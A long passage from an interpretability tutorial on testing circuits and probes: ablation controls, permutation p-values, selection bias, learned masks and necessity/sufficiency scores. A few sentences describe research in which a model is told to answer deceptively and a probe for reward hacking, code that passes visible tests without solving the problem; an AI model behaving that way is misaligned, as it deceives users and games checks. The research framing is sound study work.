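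Matching the two variables on accuracy is only useful if chance accuracy is also the same, so they should have equally many values in similar proportions. The experimenter should also match how the network obtains them. If the control u depends only on the current word, the residual stream carries it from the first layer and it will survive almost any later ablation, which would make every head look specific to z. When no good match exists, the experimenter can compare the proportional loss in standardised margin instead of the loss in accuracy.

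### Completeness and intervention selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned the comparison between target and unrelated variables into two scores. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target variable, and intervention selectivity measures how far it leaves other variables alone. (The second score has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity, which compares real and arbitrary labels.)

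Both scores come from validation probes, which the researchers train separately from any probe used to design the intervention. For erasure, the ideal result is a validation probe that gives every value of z the same probability. If z has k values, P̂ is the probe's distribution after the intervention and U is the uniform distribution, then

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P̂, U),

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For an intervention meant to swap z to another value, the ideal result is full confidence in the new value, and completeness is 1 minus the distance from that. For an unrelated variable with distributions P before the intervention and P′ after it,

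intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(P′, P)/m,

where m is the largest distance that P could have moved.

Suppose that after an erasure the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8. Then δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability for an unrelated variable moves from 0.9 to 0.7, δ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and intervention selectivity is 0.78.

Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the unrelated variable was that of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The two tend to agree in ordinary text, so a probe for one could partly rely on the other. To prevent this, the researchers trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two were independent.

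For each intervention, the table gives the two final-layer scores at the strength setting where their harmonic mean was highest.

| Intervention | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.000 | 0.716 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.892 | 0.399 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.843 | 0.369 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.734 | 0.390 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.331 | 0.779 |
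| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.296 | 0.778 |

No method scored well on both measures in every layer. Stronger interventions changed the target more thoroughly, but past a certain strength they also disturbed the other noun's number. AlterRep had the best balance in the last three layers, and the nonlinear swaps did better in the first nine.

The low completeness scores of the erasure methods should be interpreted carefully because the validation probes are frozen. A probe that answers "singular" with 95% confidence on every sentence gets a completeness of only 0.1, even though its answers carry no information about the subject. Canby and colleagues point out a related problem. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like the erased ones. They treat this as an argument against erasure itself. Refitting the probes after erasure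 would show how much linearly readable information remained. The clean accuracies were also unmatched, at 99.4% for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, found the same tension in newer models. On sentences from the same collection in Pythia-70M, AlterRep scored 0.995 on completeness but 0.323 on intervention selectivity, while FGSM scored 0.439 on completeness and 0.996 on selectivity. Their own method, which follows the gradient of the model's logit difference instead of a probe's, scored 0.934 and 0.854, so the tension is less severe for some methods. On some other grammatical tests, several methods scored 1.0 on both measures. The unrelated variable in those tests was the type of the most recent preposition, and a perfect score means little if that variable hardly changes between the test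 sentences.

An experimenter can also use selectivity and completeness to score the ablation of a head or an MLP. Leaving the network unchanged gives perfect selectivity and no completeness, while destroying it can give perfect completeness and no selectivity, so neither score is very informative alone.

### A baseline that sank a proposed circuit

Controls matter just as much when researchers keep the candidate circuit and remove everything else. In a student's thesis project on OthelloGPT, for example, the candidate looked convincing until the student compared it with a baseline.

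Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules (*Emergent World Representations*). A player who places a disc flips any straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of their own. Linear probes can read the state of each tile from the model's activations, including whether the last move flipped it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on an eight-layer version, proposed that the model computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

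The student tested a specific version of this idea, that individual MLP neurons carry out the rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified an end tile belonging to the player who had just moved, a direction, and the number of discs, from one to six, to flip before reaching that tile. The student calculated how much each neuron's average activation over 10,000 games differed when a rule applied, and assigned the neuron to the rule if the difference was above 0.17. Most rules got few or no neurons, but some got many, especially in later layers.

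For each move, a program then worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons assigned to them and mean-ablated all the others. The score measured how often the probe for flipped tiles gave the same reading in the ablated network as in the intact one, counting only tiles where its reading of the intact model had changed since the previous layer. This restriction was sensible because a single move leaves most of the board unchanged, so a score over every tile would have been near its maximum whatever the neurons did.

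The baseline mean-ablated every neuron, including those assigned to the active rules. In most layers, the proposed circuit did no better than this baseline. The probe's agreement with the intact model in those layers must therefore have come from what the ablation left in place, such as the attention heads' output, and the chosen neurons added nothing measurable.

In later layers, where the procedure kept many neurons, the circuit did beat the baseline of removing everything. Those neurons may have been the right ones, or keeping that many of any kind might have helped. A control that keeps the same number of random neurons in the same layers would distinguish these possibilities.

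The negative result isn't decisive either. The student had checked the set-up thoroughly on only one example and acknowledged that the code might have a bug. The test also covered only one set of rules and one threshold for assigning neurons, so the student counted it as only mild evidence against the "bag of heuristics" account. Before running it, the student had seen many neurons whose weights looked right for flipping and had traced two flips to single neurons. Those observations may well be correct, but they didn't identify a circuit that could perform the flips across many games.

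### How unusual the candidate is

With enough matched controls, an experimenter can calculate how often a random choice does as well as the candidate. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls at least as extreme as the candidate) / (1 + number of controls).

Suppose removing the candidate heads lowers a probe's accuracy by 35 points, and 3 of 99 matched random sets lower it by at least as much. We count the candidate along with the random sets, so p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If no random set lowers accuracy that much, p = 1/100 = 0.01, the lowest value 99 controls can give. If the candidate were just another random set, it would be equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it would come first 1% of the time. In Jiang's energy-matched tests, the probe direction did more damage than any of the 200 controls, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

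Close matching limits how small p can be. A single head in a sixteen-head layer has only fifteen others to compare with, so p can't go below 1/16, or 0.0625, however large the head's effect. Adding heads from neighbouring layers gives more controls but loosens the match. The formula is also valid only if the experimenter did not choose the candidate for its large drop, and the p-value needs correcting if the candidate was the best of many. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because a drop of half a point can beat every control if none of the controls has any effect.

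These p-values describe one trained network. A network trained from a different random seed may do the task differently, and testing more inputs or controls in the first network cannot reveal that. In one of Jiang's four GRU networks trained on Parity, the probe was perfect after the first layer, while in the other three its chance-normalised accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.25. Even a very precise measurement of one of these networks could have led to a badly wrong conclusion about GRUs in general.

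Held-out inputs and training seeds therefore need separate error estimates. The four-layer Mamba's average relative loss of 0.46 on Parity had a standard deviation of 0.40 over four seeds, so its standard error from seeds is 0.40/√4 = 0.20. If each network had 5,000 independent test inputs, the sampling error in its accuracy would be at most 0.7 percentage points. Pooling all 20,000 results as if they were independent would therefore suggest an error of less than one point in the average, when the actual uncertainty is tens of points.

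Neighbouring positions in one input sequence share most of their history, so they aren't independent examples. Jiang splits the data by sequence before separating it into positions, which keeps parts of a test sequence out of the probe's training set. Error bars should come from resampling whole sequences for the same reason. If a large language model has only one training run, an experimenter can estimate the error from inputs but not from seeds, so the result applies only to that network.

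## What gets selected when probe accuracy is the target

The ablate-and-probe procedure picks the component whose ablation lowers probe accuracy the most, so an ordinary permutation p-value isn't valid for that component. It often ranks first partly because measurement error made its drop look larger.

### The largest of 144 noisy drops

The measured drop for a component is a sum of three terms:

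measured drop = a + b + e.

Here a is the accuracy lost because the component computes z. The term b is the accuracy lost for other reasons, such as a missing input, a blocked copy of z or activations outside their usual range. The term e is sampling error, which would differ on another set of test inputs.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Suppose that none of them affects the probe, so a and b are zero, and that each measured drop has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 1,000 test inputs, the standard deviation is about that large if an ablation turns 5% of the probe's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right.

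If the accuracy drops measured for 144 irrelevant heads are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the chance that every drop is below x points is Φ(x)¹⁴⁴. The largest drop then averages about 2.6 points and exceeds 3.4 points in one search out of twenty. Testing each head separately at the 5% level would mean using a threshold of 1.64 points, which about seven of the 144 heads would pass.

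Noise can also hide a head that matters. If one head really lowers the probe's accuracy by two points and the other 143 have no effect, that head ranks first in only about 28% of searches.

Even when the winning head does matter, its measured drop is usually too large. Suppose the heads' true effects also vary, with a standard deviation of one point around zero. For normal distributions,

expected true effect = measured drop × σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²),

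where σₜ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σₑ that of the errors. Both are one point here, so the expected true effect is half the measured drop. The largest measured drop averages 3.7 points, but the true effect of the head that produced it averages only 1.9.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winning head again on inputs not used in the search. If no head matters, its drop on the new inputs averages zero instead of 2.6 points. The 1.64-point threshold is appropriate for this test because the experimenter is testing only one head. Retesting the best five heads would require a stricter threshold, about 2.3 points, to keep the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. Training a new probe on new examples also helps, since a quirk of one fitted probe can make the same head look important on every test set.

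If there isn't enough data for a second sample, the experimenter can compare the largest drop with the largest drops that chance would produce. The formula Φ(x)¹⁴⁴ is only a rough guide because it assumes independent errors, and errors are rarely independent when all heads are measured on the same inputs and against the same clean accuracy. If all the heads share half the error variance, the largest drop among irrelevant heads averages 1.9 points instead of 2.6. The following procedure preserves this shared error.

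1. For each input and head, record +1 if the ablation made the probe's answer wrong, −1 if it made the answer right and 0 if nothing changed. A head's drop is the average of its entries.
2. For each input, toss a coin and, on tails, reverse the signs of all 144 entries together.
3. Recalculate the 144 drops and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 such values, and count how many are at least as large as the largest real drop.

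If 12 of the 999 values are that large, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. This approximation improves with the number of inputs.

The largest sampling error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Xu's codeword model has 10,668,000 possible groups of four heads, and the largest of that many independent errors would average about 5.3 points, only twice the figure for 144 heads. The groups overlap, so the real figure would be lower. A drop from 96% to 61% is therefore too large to be sampling error. It will appear again on fresh data, but that will happen even if the whole drop comes from b.

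### Three forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which selecting for a proxy can fail. In the regressional form, choosing the highest value of the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If the goal is to find the component with the largest a, that difference is b + e. More test inputs reduce e, but the search still favours components with a large b.

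In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at extreme values. Among mild ablations, a larger drop may well indicate a closer connection with z. But the largest drops can come from ablations that damage most of the network, such as removing a whole layer.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A probe's reading and the model's answer often agree because both depend on the same activations. But an intervention that affects only the part of the activation that the probe reads can change the reading without changing the answer.

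### Features chosen for a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features closest to a probe's direction are the ones that affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False".

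Tiwari and colleagues' probe read the layer-20 activation at the last token of the prompt. It used a truth direction that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had introduced in 2024, and it separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues rejected a logistic regression probe, although it was also accurate, because the features it weighted most depended on the penalty for large weights. Its top 30 features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with its top 30 under no penalty.

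To get features, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few of its many features:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which is zero on most inputs. This autoencoder had 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked them in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction;
- by the model's sensitivity, which is the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to fᵢ.

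The rankings had little in common. The top 200 features in each shared only 22, although chance would give between two and three.

They then compared three equal-sized groups of features. "Shared" features ranked high on both lists, "probe-only" features ranked high for the probe but not for the model, and random features came from the rest. They ablated a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation.

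Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24% of its original size, compared with 5% for shared features. But removing probe-only features changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing 16 shared features changed 13% and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing random features changed 1%. A researcher who chose features by how far they moved the probe would have picked the probe-only features, even though they had less influence on the answers.

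The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly by their effect on the same logit difference that decides whether an answer flips. To check this, they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared features still changed more answers (12.2%) than ablating the probe-only features (8.5%). This gap of 3.7 points is modest, and slightly smaller than the 4.6 points in repeated runs without the split.

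They also checked that the ablated model still gave coherent output, meaning an answer of "True" or "False", and it always did. This is a weak test, since a model that always answered "False" would also pass, and 86 of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800 went from "True" to "False". Comparing two ablations gives better evidence against general damage. Ablating 16 shared features removed 5.7% of the activation's length, yet it changed about twice as many answers as ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe, which removed 13.9%.

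Tiwari and colleagues also made a comparison that complicates the conclusion. They trained a mask to choose features that together reproduced the probe's score on real inputs, so the selection depended on how active each feature was as well as its direction. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features in every set.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
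|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features chosen by the mask had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. So selecting features for the probe can work, but it failed when the selection used only |w·dᵢ|, which ranks a well-aligned feature highly even if it is rarely active.

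The ablate-and-probe procedure measures the change in a probe's accuracy, so it is more like the mask than the ranking by alignment. It might have found useful features on this task. But the effect on the probe did not reliably predict the effect on the answers. The 16 most aligned features moved the probe's reading three times as far as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers.

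The method also requires an autoencoder that captures the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, where the model writes code that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the 50 features that a mask ranked highest changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones. Because the features didn't explain the probe's predictions on real activations, Tiwari and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from them.

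Their main result therefore comes from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Even within that task, removing 16 shared features changed 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations but none about animal classes.

### Choosing a layer by probe accuracy

The same mistake can affect the choice of a layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang compared the layer where a probe was most accurate with the layer where ablating the probe's direction caused the largest relative loss in task accuracy. The table shows the results for pretrained models fine-tuned on Dyck-2, with layers numbered from zero.

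| Model | Most accurate layer | Loss there | Layer with largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Jiang says that the two layers differ in every pretrained model he studied, but this holds only on Dyck-2. On Parity and S3, both peaks in Pythia-160M are at layer 11, and ablating the probe's direction in Mamba-130M had almost no effect.

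The layer with the largest loss was picked from 12 or 24 noisy measurements, so its loss is probably overstated. For Pythia-160M, the standard deviation over four fine-tuning runs was 19.0 points at layer 7, so the difference between 30.2% and 18.6% is uncertain. Measuring the loss at only layers 7 and 11 in new runs would settle whether the difference is real. The difference in Mamba-130M is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

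Part of the disagreement arises because the probe in Pythia-160M is close to its maximum accuracy from layer 6 onward, so small differences decide which layer is "most accurate". Jiang's rule selects the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. Depending on the run, this is a layer between 6 and 10, which is closer to the layer where ablation does the most damage.

A layer can be important even if removing one direction from it has little effect. On Parity, Jiang ran Mamba-130M on one sequence but replaced its layer-22 activation with the one from a second sequence that had a different answer. This moved the logit of the second sequence's answer 97.5% of the way to its value in the second sequence's own run. The layer-22 activation therefore nearly determines the output, although removing the probe's direction in the late layers had almost no effect.

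*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint, reports a similar mismatch between where probes are most accurate and where edits based on them work best. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on chess moves and trained linear probes to read which piece was on each square. To change the model's record of the board, they added vectors built from the probes' weights to the activations. They then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. The probes were most accurate in later layers, but edits worked best in earlier ones. A likely reason is that an early edit leaves more layers to work out the legal moves from the changed board.

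Late interventions can work when they change the choice of move itself. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a 28-layer language model that chose moves in a board game. For pairs of boards with different best moves, the experimenters copied the activation at the answer position from a run on the first board into a run on the second. At layer 25, this made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the intervention. Copying from an unrelated board had that effect in only 12 cases, and copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change the model's behaviour. By layer 25, the activation at that position may already contain the chosen move, so copying it could transfer the decision without any further calculation about the board. The best layer for an intervention therefore depends on what the intervention changes, which a probe's accuracy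 doesn't show.

### Learning a mask over the weights

A search that removes one head at a time has at most 144 candidates in GPT-2 small. A mask that can keep or remove each of n weights has 2ⁿ, far too many to test separately, so researchers use gradient descent to find a good one. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush used to extract linguistic subnetworks from BERT, minimises

probe loss(V · f(x; m ⊙ θ), z) + λ × (number of weights kept).

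Here θ is the network's trained weights, which stay frozen, and m is the mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. The function f gives the masked network's activation for the input x, V is a classification layer that the search trains together with the mask, and λ sets the penalty for keeping weights.

A mask this flexible can create the variable it is supposed to find. Suppose a neuron receives z through a weight of 1 and a second copy of z through a weight of −1. The copies cancel, so the neuron's output in the intact network is always zero. A mask that deletes the second weight changes the output to z. A probe on the masked network then reads z perfectly, although the intact neuron never output it.

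Cao and colleagues' test with a reset BERT encoder only partly controls for this. It measures how much the trained weights add to the score, and they added far more for parsing than for part-of-speech tagging. But a trained network could still contain the cancelling copies in the example above.

Circuit probing, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, gives the search less freedom. It masks neurons inside a single attention or MLP block and trains no classification layer. Instead, it adjusts the mask so that the block's outputs point in similar directions for inputs with the same value of z and in different directions otherwise. One way to write this loss for input i is

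−ln(Σ e^(−dᵢⱼ/T) over j with the same z / Σ e^(−dᵢⱼ/T) over all j ≠ i),

where dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the outputs for inputs i and j, and T sets how quickly distant outputs stop counting. A penalty again favours small circuits, and training gradually turns the mask into a set of yes-or-no choices.

To test the result, Lepori and colleagues pick one random output for each value of z, then label each held-out input with the z value of the nearest example. This classifier is so simple that it can do little to compensate for a poor circuit.

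They also tested whether the mask would find a variable that the model doesn't use. They trained a small transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113, which requires a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes both predicted b² with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies b also determines b². Circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance is about 50%, because two values of b usually have the same square modulo 113, so a method that only recognises b will still be right about half the time, when the example and the test input have the same b.

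This is good evidence that the mask could not create just any variable in that network. But when Lepori and colleagues ablated the "circuit" that the search had returned for b², the model's performance collapsed, as it did when they ablated the circuit for a². They argue that this isn't a problem, because they already knew from the low score that the circuit didn't compute b². That is reasonable, but it means that the damage from ablating a learned mask can help identify a circuit only after the held-out classification has succeeded.

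Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were specific. They trained one model on two arithmetic tasks that shared an intermediate variable, and each task also needed a variable of its own. Ablating the circuit for the shared variable lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Ablating the circuit for the first task's own variable left accuracy at 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other. Ablating the circuit for the second task's own variable left accuracy at 4.8% on that task and 48% on the other. These ablations covered only the one weight matrix where the two circuits differed, which the researchers chose after inspecting the circuits, so the test should be repeated on another trained model.

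Researchers looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that compute whether a subject is singular or plural. Ablating the circuit in layer 6's attention block made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including on sentences with a more complex structure than those used to train the mask that selected the circuit. Ablating five random sets of neurons of the same size from outside the circuit did not make the model worse at this.

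The new sentence structures are a strong check against overfitting, but the random sets are a weaker control. Five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6, and the expected pattern was clearest in layer 6. A random set also isn't comparable to one tuned by thousands of gradient updates. A better control would be to train a second mask of the same size with the same objective but different labels, then ablate that. Lepori and colleagues did not find a circuit for subject–verb agreement in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

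### Rewarding task damage and penalising general damage

If the score is what goes wrong, an obvious response is to build a better one. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, to search GPT-2 small's 144 heads. At each step the agent zero-ablates one head and receives

reward = (drop in task logit difference) − (rise in loss on ordinary text).

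Both terms come from the model's output, so no probe is involved. Subtracting the rise in loss is meant to penalise heads the model needs for everything.

Khadka trained the agent on two tasks: continuing a repeated sequence, and identifying which of two named people receives something. In each episode the agent ablated 50 different heads, one at a time, and its score was the highest reward among them. It averaged 3.408 and 2.976 on these tasks. The best single head, which Khadka found by testing all 144, averaged 3.402 and 2.948. The agent can't beat an exhaustive search on the same inputs, so the small differences must come from different episodes.

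This result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because 50 random heads would include the best one 35% of the time. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, random choices averaged 1.395 and the best head scored 2.175. The agent scored 1.467 without a task label and 2.178 when Khadka labelled the task as repeated sequences. Without a label, it reached 2.103 if it could test five heads at each step and keep the best. But over 50 steps that takes 250 ablations, more than the 144 needed to test every head once.

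Some of the agent's choices agree with earlier research. On the task with two names, its ten most frequent choices included three of the four heads known to stop the model from repeating the wrong name, but none of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Ablating just one of these copying heads does little damage because backup heads take over. Khadka therefore describes the method as finding single-head bottlenecks instead of whole circuits.

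Khadka reports no case of the agent exploiting the reward. An early version settled on almost the same choices every time, but he attributes that to training on too little data per update. The reward can still lead to misleading choices. As he acknowledges, its two terms have different units, and in practice the penalty for raising the loss is likely to be small. Skipping a whole layer of GPT-2 Medium raised its loss by only 0.050 nats, whereas the best rewards here are between 2 and 3.4. Suppose one head lowers the logit difference by 3.0 and raises the loss by 0.5 nats, while another lowers it by 2.0 and raises the loss by 0.01. The first gets the higher reward, 2.5 compared with 1.99, even though it does far more general damage.

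The reward also keeps rising after an ablation has removed all the task information. If the intact model's logit for the right answer is 3 higher than for the wrong one, an ablation that makes the two equal scores 3 before the penalty, and one that puts the wrong answer ahead by 2 scores 5. Zero ablation can put the wrong answer ahead by inserting a misleading value, so a head's score can reflect more than the information it supplied. An experimenter could cap the task term at the intact model's logit difference and weight the penalty so that heads with no special role in the task score about zero.

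Another version of Khadka's work drops this reward and trains the agent to keep a small set of connections that reproduces the full model's output. Khadka recognises that an agent might earn that reward without finding the real mechanism, so he compares the circuits with components that other researchers had already identified. For six behaviours left out of training, the circuits contained most or all of those components, including 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This overlap is useful evidence because the reward didn't depend on the known components. But a circuit with hundreds of connections can include many of the model's 144 heads by chance, so the overlap should be compared with that of random circuits of the same size.

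## Testing a circuit against the model's own output

Researchers can test whether a model uses a circuit by measuring task loss instead of probe accuracy. The circuit is necessary if task loss rises when they ablate it, and sufficient if task loss stays low when they ablate everything else.

A circuit can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose heads P and Q both carry z to the last position, and later layers can use either copy. Removing P alone doesn't change the output, so P isn't necessary, but P can still be part of a circuit that does the task without Q. The reverse happens in the network that compares the parities of two numbers. The network can't do the task without the head that carries the first parity, but it also fails if only that head is kept, because the MLP that compares the parities is gone.

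### Putting both tests on one scale

A rise of one nat may be a disaster on one task and minor on another, so researchers usually normalise the result. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m measures performance on the task. m(M) is its value for the intact model, m(C) its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) its value when everything is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it matches the model. The benchmark uses the logit difference for m, but task loss works too, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. If task loss is 0.40 in the intact model, 3.40 with everything ablated and 0.70 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is (0.70 − 3.40)/(0.40 − 3.40) = 0.9.

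Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put necessity on the same scale:

necessity = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M∖C) is the performance after ablating only the circuit. If that raises task loss from 0.40 to 2.20 in the same example, necessity is 0.6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns this scale round and calls it completeness, so a perfect circuit there has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

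A high necessity score can still come from general damage to the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore cap the score at 1 and subtract the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks, counting any improvement as zero. If a circuit scores 0.9 on its own task and 0.3 and −0.1 on two others, the average damage to the others is 0.15 and the final score is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The cap stops ablations from scoring higher for doing more than erasing the task information, as they could under Khadka's reward.

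The two tests can favour very different sets of components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In GPT-2 and three models with three to four billion parameters, ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1. The circuits that could do the task alone were often much larger, so a few connections whose removal breaks a behaviour may not be enough to produce it.

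Self-repair can also distort a necessity test. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, those heads scored only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, although the main heads should score higher. They then averaged over many ablations in which they held randomly chosen later heads at their values from the intact run, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. However, holding heads at their earlier values can create combinations of activations that the intact model never produces.

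### Circuits small enough to test both ways

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) reported both tests on models that OpenAI trained to have simple circuits. Training forced most weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had few connections. The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

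For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They replaced every node outside the circuit, where a node is a small unit such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, with its mean over the training distribution. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

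The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP detects the mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

To test necessity, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, which severely impaired performance on the tasks. This result is good evidence because the search selected only for low task loss and small size, not for nodes that the intact model needs. The test also guards against a mask that creates a variable in a neuron by deleting one of two inputs that cancel, because ablating that neuron in the intact model would change nothing.

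After pruning, the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, because the pruned models' confidence was often badly off. The sufficiency result, a loss of 0.15, was therefore measured with this correction applied. The researchers say it is unclear whether the correction is principled in general.

They also used a circuit from another of their models to predict new mistakes, which tests what the circuit computes more directly than either ablation does. This circuit, which closes nested lists, averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. A later head compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two. If that is how the model works, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model did fail in this way. It also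 closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets.

These circuits still don't pass causal scrubbing, the strictest available test, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. In this test, the model must still perform the task when nodes outside the circuit take any value they had in training, not just the mean, and when values with the same claimed meaning are swapped. Gao and colleagues found that even the requirement for outside nodes was much harder to meet than mean ablation. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the tasks are simple. The results show that small circuits can pass both tests, but not that circuits in ordinary language models can be isolated as cleanly.

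### Readable values that the output doesn't read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used the model's output to test a plausible story that probes had suggested. They trained transformers to convert numbers between bases. The input gives a number N, a base B and a position D, and the network must output the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

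The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. If N is 255 and B is 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data.

The natural way to compute the formula is to calculate B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes seemed to find these steps inside the network. Since the targets are numbers, the researchers scored the probes by R², the share of the variance that a probe explains. At the token for D, R² reached 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient N/B^D, whether or not the quotient was rounded down. Probes recovered the final answer best in the last layer at an output position, with an R² of 0.94.

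A simple baseline that predicted the same quantities directly from N, B and D gave an R² of 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, too low to explain these scores. But probes could also read much of this information from networks with random weights. For the quotients at the token for D, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D, to see what those positions took from it. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but accuracy fell to 91.04% when they also blocked layers 2 and 3, and to 35.06% when they added layer 1. Attention to D in the early layers clearly mattered, but the quotient was already readable in early layers, so this didn't show what information the attention carried.

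They then replaced the values that the output positions read from the token for D with the corresponding values from a second prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. If the output positions were reading a quotient, values from a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer. But the networks gave the original answer every time when only N or only B differed, and the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time when only D differed.

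A probe can therefore read quotients from the token for D, but the output positions use only the value of D from it. A component could be essential to a quotient probe at that token yet have no effect on the answer. This is a more extreme version of the gap Tiwari and colleagues found between the features a truth probe uses and the features that affect a model's answers.

Darade and Thorat got a different picture of the circuit from a sufficiency test, in which they searched for the attention connections that the task needs and blocked the rest. Accuracy was still 93.40% with about a fifth of the candidate connections left unblocked, counting each layer separately. N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes found appeared in all three networks.

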